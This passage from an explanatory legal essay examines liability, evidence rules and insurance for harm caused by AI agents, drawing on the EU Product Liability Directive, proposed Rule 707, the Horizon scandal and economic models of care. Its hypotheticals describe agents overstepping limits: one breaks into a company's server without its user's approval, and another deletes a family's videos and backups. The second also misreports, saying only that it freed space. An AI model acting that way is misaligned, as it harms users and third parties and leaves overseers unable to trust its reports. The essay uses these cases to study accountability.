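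This is reasonable for a company that deletes old emails, since storing everything forever would be expensive and bad for privacy. But it also lets a developer reduce its legal risk by deleting traces as soon as possible, and the victim of a silent failure is especially likely to complain after the traces are gone.

### The Directive's disclosure duty and presumptions

European courts have traditionally given claimants much less access to a defendant's files. The Product Liability Directive partly makes up for this by allowing claimants who present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible to ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when a trace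 runs to thousands of lines.

Under the conditions below, a court must also presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove. The defendant may try to rebut the presumption.

| What the court presumes | Condition |
|---|---|
| Defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as the court requires |
| Defect | The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
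| Defect | The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use |
| Causal link | The product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect |
| Defect, causal link or both | Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, especially because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely |

Suppose Marta asks a commercial agent to free up space on her family's computer. By morning, ten years of home videos have disappeared from the computer and its online backup. The agent reports only that it freed 400 gigabytes. A recovery firm charges €2,500 to restore some of the videos. The Directive covers this kind of loss.

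Marta gives the court her instruction, the agent's report and the backup service's record of when the files disappeared. This evidence should make her claim plausible. The court orders the developer to disclose the trace of the session, the agent's settings and its tests of file deletion, but not its training data. The developer refuses, so the court must presume that the agent was defective.

Marta still has to show that the defect caused her loss. The presumption about typical damage should help, but nobody has described the defect that the court is presuming, so the developer could ask what the damage is supposed to be typical of. A court would probably answer that lost files are typical of an agent that deletes things without adequate checks. The developer could rebut this by proving that Marta's son had deleted the videos, but its best evidence would be the trace it refused to disclose.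 Marta also has to prove the amount of her loss, because no presumption covers it.

The outcome is less certain if the developer replies that it deletes all traces after a week. The duty to disclose covers only evidence the defendant has, so the developer could argue that it has not breached it. The Directive's recitals partly address this by treating a product that lacks legally required logging as one that breaks a safety rule, but no logging rule applies to Marta's household agent. She would have to argue that wiping a backup during a tidying job was an obvious malfunction, or that her case was too complex to prove and a defect was likely. She might well succeed, but the developer would have avoided the simplest presumption by deleting the traces. National legislators could close this gap by requiring traces from commercial agents to be kept for a fixed period.

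Z cannot use any of this, because the Directive does not compensate companies. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have given claimants similar help in negligence cases involving AI.

### Experts, and machines in place of experts

Once Z has the trace, it must show that the record is genuine. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, it can do this with evidence that the logging system produces accurate results, or with a certificate from a qualified person. This authenticates the stated reasoning as something the model wrote, but doesn't prove why the assistant broke in.

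An expert then has to interpret the evidence. Under Rule 702, the party calling the expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and reliably applies a reliable method. An engineer who restored the assistant and re-ran the errand 200 times could explain the method and its margin of error. An engineer who had only read the trace and testified that the assistant "decided Alice's consent didn't matter" would have much more trouble doing so.

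Z might prefer to feed the trace to another AI system and show the jury its diagnosis, which would cost less than hiring an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, noted that Rule 702 does not clearly apply when nobody testifies as an expert. A technician who ran the system might present its output without knowing how reliable it was. The committee's proposed Rule 707 would hold such output to the same reliability requirements as an expert's opinion.

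The proposal has stalled. Some public commentators saw no problem yet to solve, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the advisory committee rewrote the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require an expert except in exceptional circumstances, but chose not to publish the new version for comment. In June its parent committee sent the rule back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee planned to consult technology experts at its autumn meeting. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. Utah's own Rule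 707 on machine-generated evidence took effect on 6 March 2026, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026).

The draft note to the federal rule is still a good guide to what a judge should ask about an AI diagnosis. It suggests checking what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether independent testers have validated the system in circumstances like those of the case. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless validation studies show a low error rate. Current tools for finding the faulty step in an agent's run would probably not meet this standard, since they often pick the wrong step.

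The rule would not cover most of the trace, because a list of commands with their times is not an expert opinion. Calling an engineer to prove every line would be wasteful. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, the committee's reporter raised a related worry that abolishing the existing rule on authenticating computer output could make it harder to introduce "simple machine-generated evidence".

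### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Courts can convict people wrongly when they trust a computer's records too readily, as happened in Britain's Post Office scandal. Horizon was the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied for Post Office branches. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office blamed the subpostmaster who ran the branch. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting based on Horizon's figures, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The High Court later found that errors in Horizon had caused phantom losses, as Computer Weekly reports, and in May 2024 Parliament quashed the convictions.

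A change in evidence law made the prosecutions easier. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer's record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded in 1997 that the section "serves no useful purpose", the Law Gazette reports. Since the section's repeal, criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly. If the defendant can show that it may not have been, the prosecution must prove that it was, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

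Subpostmasters had no practical way to raise doubt about the computer system. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* notes that they were neither IT experts nor forensic accountants, so they could not find the faults on their own. They could only point to the shortfall, which the prosecution was already treating as evidence of theft.

Alice could face a similar problem. Suppose Y's log records "user approved, 00:03", but she was asleep at that time. A fault may have caused a timeout to be recorded as consent. If a court presumed the log was correct, Alice would have to find that fault in software she had never seen. It is unclear whether an English court would presume this in a claim for compensation. Mayer Brown writes that no presumption replaced the old rule in civil cases, but according to an article in Computer Weekly, courts apply one in both civil and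 criminal proceedings.

The government has not yet reformed the presumption. It asked for evidence in early 2025 and suggested that any new rule should cover material that software generates, including AI output, but not material that a device only captures, such as text messages. An agent's trace contains both kinds, because the harness captures the commands and the model generates its stated reasons for them. Courts might therefore have to apply different rules to neighbouring lines of the same file.

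In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption about computers by statute, but withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, thought the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which came into force on 5 October, left the part on hearsay evidence unchanged. It is also doubtful that procedural rules could do much about the presumption, which is common law. The minutes of the committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) record its view that the rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, which remains a matter for the common law.

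Other countries ask for more. Arbuthnot told the Lords, citing a letter from the minister, that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that German courts expect systems to meet formal test protocols. The barrister Paul Marshall, who represented subpostmasters, proposes that anyone relying on computer evidence should automatically have to disclose how they manage the system, according to Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*. His proposal would suit AI agents well. According to Westminster Brief, one peer in the March debate asked how people could dispute a glitch without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. Under Marshall's proposal, they would at least learn about known faults.

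In the Horizon cases, the British presumption favoured the organisation that controlled the computer, whereas the European Directive's presumptions favour the person who lacks access to it. The Directive's presumptions are much easier to justify, because the other side can usually produce the evidence to rebut them.

### Agents that hire other agents

Disclosure works best when one company has the whole trace, but increasingly no company does. Srinivasan, on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, describes systems in which a coordinating agent splits a request into parts and passes them to specialist agents, often built by other companies. The coordinator chooses the specialists as it works, so no person has approved the combination, and the deployer may not know which agents took part.

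Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for a refundable hotel room. The assistant passes the job to a hotel agent, which has a payment agent buy a non-refundable room for €3,000. The assistant's log contains the word "refundable", but the hotel agent's log shows an instruction without it. Even if each company produces an honest and complete record of its own agent, a court still can't tell whether the word disappeared before the message left or after it arrived.

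Srinivasan argues that this makes several legal doctrines harder to apply. Product liability treats the company that assembles a product as responsible for choosing its components, but here software chose them after the sale. Courts can hold several wrongdoers liable together, but they need evidence of what each contributed. Srinivasan also complains that California's AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, does not specify which of several companies loses that defence. As worded, the law removes it from all of them, but without a record of the handoffs nobody can show which company was at fault.

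Srinivasan would require a log of every handoff, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity that links it to its developer. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a similar record called "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain from the source data to the effects of an action, with an entry for each handoff. Much of the technology already exists. The OpenTelemetry project has published conventions for tracing agents' actions and tool calls, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol defines how agents from different providers communicate. Srinivasan thinks a law is still needed to make companies use this technology.

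In the hotel example, the two companies could each keep a signed copy of the message, and comparing the copies would settle the dispute quickly. But handoff logs would also leave card numbers, addresses and medical details with companies the user has never heard of, so a duty to keep them would need limits on access and a date for deletion. The logs also would not help with an agent that someone runs at home or one whose developer is beyond the court's reach.

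Srinivasan also asks legislators to decide who pays when several companies' agents cause harm together. One option is to presume that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. This could be hard on a developer whose agent hired a faulty specialist agent, but that developer chose to let its agent recruit others. Unlike the traveller, it can also refuse to deal with agents that keep no records.

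### Questions a court should and should not ask

Courts can answer many of the important questions in Alice's case from ordinary records. Y's settings would show whether the assistant could run commands without approval, and the trace would show what it did after the outage. Y's test results and internal messages would show what Y knew about the assistant's tendency to act this way and whether anyone had proposed blocking it. Judges and juries don't need a theory of machine autonomy to decide these questions, since they already decide similar ones about lorries and lifts.

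Presumptions are more useful where the answer depends on records that only the companies could have kept. Z may be unable to prove whether the fault lay in the model or the harness, or whether a block that Y never tested would have worked. Once Z has shown that the assistant broke in and has given a plausible account of the fault, it would be fair to make the companies disprove that account. Current negligence law mostly does not shift the burden of proof that far. The presumption should not apply to Alice, because she never had the trace.

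The more useful questions for a court are whether Y let the assistant act without approval and what Y knew at the time. Courts should avoid trying to decide why the model really went ahead, or whether it understood that it was doing wrong, because no available evidence can settle either question and the victims' claims do not depend on them. They should also avoid ranking agents by how well they correct themselves, since small differences in test results may be due to chance.

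## Which allocation of liability would prevent the most harm

Liability can prevent harm because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Economists compare liability rules mainly by this effect, looking for the rule that minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions. That rule may still allow some accidents, since preventing the last few can cost more than the harm they do.

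### The cheapest avoider

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) suggests putting the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. If nobody knows who that is, the cost should go to the party that can most easily get the cheapest avoider to act.

In Alice's case, the cheapest precaution was probably either better training by the model developer or a block in Company Y's harness, and an outsider can't easily tell which. The second part of the principle therefore favours making Y pay. Y deals with the model developer and can demand a safer model or switch to another, while Alice and the cloud provider Z have no such influence. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. Both answers lead to the same company when the company that trains the model also builds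 the agent.

The principle might also leave the loss with the victim, Z, if Z could have kept agents out with a ten-dollar change to its settings. Many people would find that unfair. Calabresi and Melamed accept that efficiency is only one reason for choosing a rule, alongside the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice.

### The formula for reasonable care

Under Hand's formula, B < P × L, a party must take a precaution if it costs less (B) than the expected harm (P × L). The formula comes from a case about an accident in New York Harbor in January 1944. The barge *Anna C* broke loose after a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines, and a tanker's propeller pierced it. The barge's attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour.

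In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) held that the barge owner should have had an attendant on board during working hours in such a busy harbour. He reached this decision without putting numbers on the burden, the probability or the loss. He left open whether the same applied at night, because "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". Alice, who was asleep while her assistant worked, could similarly argue that she should not have to supervise it at all hours.

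The attendant's absence reduced the owner's compensation for the sinking but not for the collision, because an attendant could have called for pumps but could not have stopped the barge from drifting. The cost of a precaution should therefore be weighed against only the expected harm it would prevent.

### One agent, two precautions

Suppose an agent carries out a million tasks a year, and one in 10,000 causes a stranger to lose $5,000. That is 100 incidents and $500,000 of expected harm a year. The developer can halve the number of incidents with a fix that costs $100,000 a year. Users can also review the agent's work before it takes effect, which catches 60 per cent of the errors and costs 50 cents' worth of their time per task, or $500,000 a year.

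The fix prevents $250,000 of harm for $100,000, so the developer should make it. User review would cost $500,000 and prevent $300,000 of harm without the fix or $150,000 with it, so it isn't worth doing in either case.

If each incident costs $50,000 instead, the expected harm is $5 million. The fix prevents $2.5 million of it. Review then prevents 60 per cent of the remaining $2.5 million, or $1.5 million, for $500,000. Both precautions are now worthwhile.

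| Precautions taken | Total yearly cost at $5,000 per incident | Total yearly cost at $50,000 per incident |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Developer's fix | $350,000 | $2,600,000 |
| User review | $700,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Both | $700,000 | $1,600,000 |

Each total includes the cost of the precautions and the remaining harm. With the fix in place, review is worthwhile if an incident costs more than about $16,700.

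The result depends heavily on how many errors users catch. If the fix is better self-correction, most of the remaining errors may be hidden. If users caught only 15 per cent of those, review would cost $500,000 and prevent $375,000 of harm, so it would not be worthwhile even at the higher loss.

### Care and the amount of activity

Negligence law gives the developer a reason to make the fix, because it may have to pay if it doesn't. But 50 incidents a year still happen after the fix, and a careful developer pays for none of them. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) explains why this rule leads to too many accidents. Negligence gives drivers a reason to be careful, but careful drivers are not liable to the pedestrians they injure, so they consider only their own benefit when deciding how much to drive.

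The same happens when a business causes the harm. If careful taxi drivers don't pay for accidents, fares won't include the cost of those accidents, and people will take too many taxis. Under strict liability, drivers pay even when they are careful, so fares rise by the expected cost of accidents and demand falls.

In the $5,000 example, the harm left after the fix is 25 cents per task. Under negligence, a user might send the agent on an errand worth only ten cents more than the price, even though it imposes an expected loss of 25 cents on strangers. Under strict liability, the developer would add 25 cents to the price and the user would drop the errand. This matters especially for closed-loop agents, because it takes no effort to have one retry all night or to run 50 copies. A court could in principle find the fortieth retry careless, but only if it knew what the errand was worth.

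Strict liability also encourages precautions that courts cannot check. Shavell (2018) gives the example of drivers who text because they expect nobody can prove it. For an AI developer, one such precaution might be how hard its staff look for dangerous behaviour before release. A court can examine the tests they ran, but it will struggle to identify the ones they should have thought of.

Strict liability also has a weakness, because victims who receive full compensation whenever they are careful have no reason to limit their own risky activities. Pedestrians, for example, may walk too much. Shavell proves that no rule based on care and harm can give both sides the right incentives, because each would have to bear the whole loss. The choice therefore depends on whose activity it is more important to limit. For harm to third parties, this favours strict liability, since making Z store fewer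 documents for fear of other people's agents would achieve little.

When an AI agent harms its own user, the best allocation of liability depends on what users know about the risk. In Shavell's example of food poisoning, diners who know how risky each restaurant is will avoid the dangerous ones, even if restaurants are never liable, but diners who know only the average risk can't reward a restaurant for being safer. Most users of AI agents likewise don't know how risky each agent is, so market pressure alone is unlikely to make agents safe enough.

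### What each view would lead people to do

Under the strict version of the view that autonomy changes nothing, the user pays for the harm. At $5,000 per incident, users would sensibly skip the review, but the developer would have little reason to make the fix unless customers could recognise a safer agent and would pay more for it. The moderate version, which only stops defendants from blaming the AI, leaves the parties with whatever incentives negligence law gives them.

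Under the control view, the developer bears the loss and makes the fix if the product doesn't require supervision. If the product does require supervision, the user bears the loss, and the developer may never make the fix even though it is the best precaution available. When incidents cost $50,000 and both precautions are worthwhile, putting the whole loss on one party leaves the other with no direct reason to act.

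If the developer pays without proof of fault, it makes the fix whether the loss is $5,000 or $50,000 and includes the cost of the remaining harm in its price. Users then have no reason to review anything. That doesn't matter at $5,000, but at $50,000 review would save $1 million a year after its own cost. The developer could hire reviewers itself, or the law could make careless users pay a share of the loss.

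A negligence rule leads to the right precautions at both levels, but only if victims can prove their cases. At the lower level, skipping the fix causes $250,000 of harm a year. If victims can prove only a quarter of that harm, the developer expects to pay $62,500, which is less than the fix costs. Victims' difficulty in obtaining and interpreting traces therefore makes accidents more likely and leaves some victims without compensation.

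### Incentives to change the label

A rule tied to autonomy could reward a developer for adding a confirmation box that nobody reads. In the $5,000 example, if the developer pays only when the agent acts without approval, it could make the $100,000 fix and still owe $250,000 a year. Or it could add the box for almost nothing and owe nothing, even though there would still be 100 incidents a year.

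Users have the opposite incentive. If a business can escape liability by delegating the whole task, it may switch off approvals that its staff could have used well. If each incident costs $50,000, those approvals might have been worth far more than they cost.

Such a rule could also discourage useful self-correction. Suppose a developer designs a feature that lets an agent notice when it has sent a file to the wrong person and withdraw it immediately, without asking anyone. The feature would cut the harm from $500,000 to $250,000. But if it also moved the agent into the class for which developers are liable, the developer's liability would rise from nothing to $250,000, and the developer would probably leave the feature out. A deployer worried about its own classification might make the agent wait until morning for permission to correct the mistake.

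These are predictions, since no country yet applies a sliding scale of this kind to software agents, but they are still a strong reason not to make liability depend on an autonomy level. Courts can consider how much freedom a company gave its agent when deciding whether the company was careful, without letting the company escape liability by adding a button.

### Machines that are safer than people

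*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) argues that strict liability may cause accidents by slowing the adoption of machines that are safer than people. A human driver has to pay damages only if they were careless, but the maker of a defective self-driving car has to pay even if the company was careful. The law therefore favors human drivers even when self-driving cars are safer.

Abbott imagines two vehicles that each travel ten billion miles. A human drives one and causes 100 deaths, one every 100 million miles. A computer that is ten times safer drives the other and causes 10, for a total of 110. Making the computer another ten times safer would reduce the total to 101, but replacing the human with a second copy of the original computer would reduce it to 20. Abbott concludes that at some point it is better to weaken the incentive for small improvements in order to speed up adoption.

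Under the proposal, a maker that proves its machine is safer on average than a person would be liable only for negligence. The court would ask whether the machine's act was careless, not whether its design was. If a carmaker had predicted one death every 200 million miles and its cars then caused one every 50 million, strict liability would return. Abbott would eventually hold people to the standard of the safer machine.

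The argument is weaker if strict liability adds little to the price. If a car causes one death every billion miles and each death costs the maker $10 million, the maker needs to charge only one cent more per mile. That increase seems unlikely to keep many people driving themselves. Lawmakers could also remove the disadvantage by making human drivers strictly liable.

Abbott's example also assumes that total mileage stays the same. Many agents do errands that nobody would have paid a person to do, so they add new risks instead of replacing larger human ones. For those errands, the relevant comparison is with not doing them at all.

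Proving that an agent is safer than a person would also be difficult. Abbott acknowledges that makers would have an incentive to misrepresent their products' safety. Even an honest developer would struggle to measure rare failures, and an agent with a better average record than a person could still pose an unusual danger. Alice's assistant, for example, might make fewer booking errors than a human assistant but be much more likely to break into a server.

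But in that case, Abbott's rule would probably help Z. A reasonable person would not have broken in, so the assistant's act would count as negligent even if Y had designed the assistant carefully. The lighter standard would protect Y mainly against claims over mistakes that a careful person might also have made.

### The loss left when everyone was careful

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a rule they call manufacturer residual liability. A careless operator pays for the accident, and a careless victim bears the loss. If both took care, the manufacturer pays, whether or not its product was defective. ("Operator" here means the person using the robot, so Alice would be one.)

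They argue that courts can judge whether someone ignored a warning but not whether a company should have invented a safer robot. Making the company pay for the remaining accidents gives it a reason to do the research without a court having to decide how much was enough. In their model, the manufacturer's total cost is

K = r + (wz/r)pL

where r is its spending on research, w is how much operators use the robot, z is how much potential victims expose themselves to it, p is the probability of an accident given everyone's care, and L is the loss. Doubling r halves the expected harm. The manufacturer keeps spending until another dollar of research saves only a dollar of harm, which is also the best level for society.

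The rule works well in the example. At $5,000 per incident, users don't need to review anything, so the developer bears the losses and makes the fix. At $50,000, users must review or risk liability, and the developer still makes the fix because it must pay for the $1 million of harm that remains.

Careful users pay nothing for the accidents that still happen, so they may use the robot too much. Guerra and colleagues propose that the manufacturer measure usage and charge users for the risk. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers could do this easily, but one that has released a model for download could not. Guerra and colleagues also suggest inspections to remove old and unsafe robots, because a manufacturer that has gone out of business would not respond to the liability rule.

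The rule's main weakness for AI agents is that it relies on careful users. In the model, the manufacturer pays nothing when an operator is careless. If most users approve requests without reading them, the developer could escape much of its liability and would have less reason to do the research. It would also have a strong incentive to prove that users were careless. Guerra and colleagues see this as an advantage, because manufacturers would build robots that record evidence. But the developer of an agent usually controls the trace and writes the approval requests, so it could design both partly to collect evidence against its customers. Courts could limit this by treating a failure to review a request as careless only when an ordinary user could have reviewed it properly.

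The proposal also excludes robots that work without any human control, and treats the manufacturer as a single company. It doesn't settle how Y and the model developer should share the loss. When nobody supervises an agent, the operator's care matters much less, and the rule is close to ordinary strict liability.

Casey (2019) argues in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that the law can protect victims by making fault easier to establish, without overturning conventional liability. Lior's example of a self-driving car that runs a red light shows how this might work, since a court could infer fault without examining the software. The same inference could help Z, but it would not give a careful developer any reason to reduce the harm that remains.

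### Defendants who cannot pay

All these rules depend on the liable party being able to pay. Suppose a small developer has $1 million in assets and faces a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 million loss. It could spend $200,000 to reduce the chance to 1 per cent, which would prevent $400,000 of expected harm. But the company can lose only its $1 million, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by only $40,000, and it will probably take the risk instead.

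Insurance can correct this if the policy covers the full loss and the premium reflects the risk. The premium would then fall by about $400,000 when the developer took the precaution. If the insurer charged every developer the same premium, taking the precaution would save the developer nothing. A company with few assets may decline to buy insurance, since it would be paying to cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people. This is an argument for compulsory insurance, as long as insurers can measure the risk well enough to price it.

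Insurers are still working out how to cover harm caused by AI. Until recently, many business policies didn't mention AI and so covered some AI losses by default, which lawyers call "silent AI". Lyons (2026) reports in *Arising Out of AI?* that the organisation that drafts standard forms for American liability insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" a system that can create content, including text and code, which would include most agents built on language models. According to Lyons, the exclusions exist because one error can produce thousands of claims and insurers have little past data.

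*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. Those requests do not show how many policies now contain the exclusions. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are instead adding explicit cover for AI.

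Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies without excluding AI, as Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports. If Z had a cyber policy, it might therefore cover the break-in, because somebody else's software entered Z's servers without permission. Cover is less certain for a company whose own agent causes a loss while using access the company gave it. Some insurers may decide that there was no cyber event if the agent was "acting as designed" when it made a costly decision. Policies would then not cover many of the mistakes closed-loop agents are likely to make.

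Insurers may also start to supervise agents. Snape's *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (2026) reports a warning from the broker Lockton that autonomous transactions could change how insurers assess and price risk, as human safeguards become less effective. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, has raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block harmful actions and insure the risk that remains, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). A company that pays for the harmful actions it misses has a good reason to block them well. Investors like the idea, but their funding does not show that it reduces losses.

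### Evidence that liability changes developers' conduct

There is very little direct evidence that liability makes AI developers more careful. The effect is hard to measure because American courts have seldom applied tort law to software and, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the makers of automated vehicles escaped liability in most of the cases filed before *Benavides*.

Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies towards better testing, an opinion based on its effect in computer security. He also thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they consider AI socially useful. Developers may therefore have the least reason to expect the rule that does best in much of the economic analysis.

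Abbott cites research by the economist Amy Finkelstein, which found that protecting manufacturers from liability through a compensation fund encouraged them to develop vaccines. This suggests that liability affects investment, but it is indirect evidence about preventing harm because it concerns how many products companies develop rather than how safe they make them.

Companies also change their conduct for reasons other than liability. Uber put a second operator back in its test cars after the Tempe crash, and Railway changed how its deletion requests worked after PocketOS lost its data. Bad publicity, worried customers and regulators could each explain such changes. In October 2026, according to Eastland, a new federal task force told AI developers to disclose and fix security incidents or face unspecified consequences. This will make the effect of private lawsuits even harder to isolate.

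The European Union's new product liability rules may provide a better test, because they cover deleted family photographs but not mistaken payments. Researchers could compare how much effort developers put into preventing each kind of error before and after the rules took effect. If developers improved their safeguards against deletion much more than those against mistaken payments, liability would be a plausible explanation.
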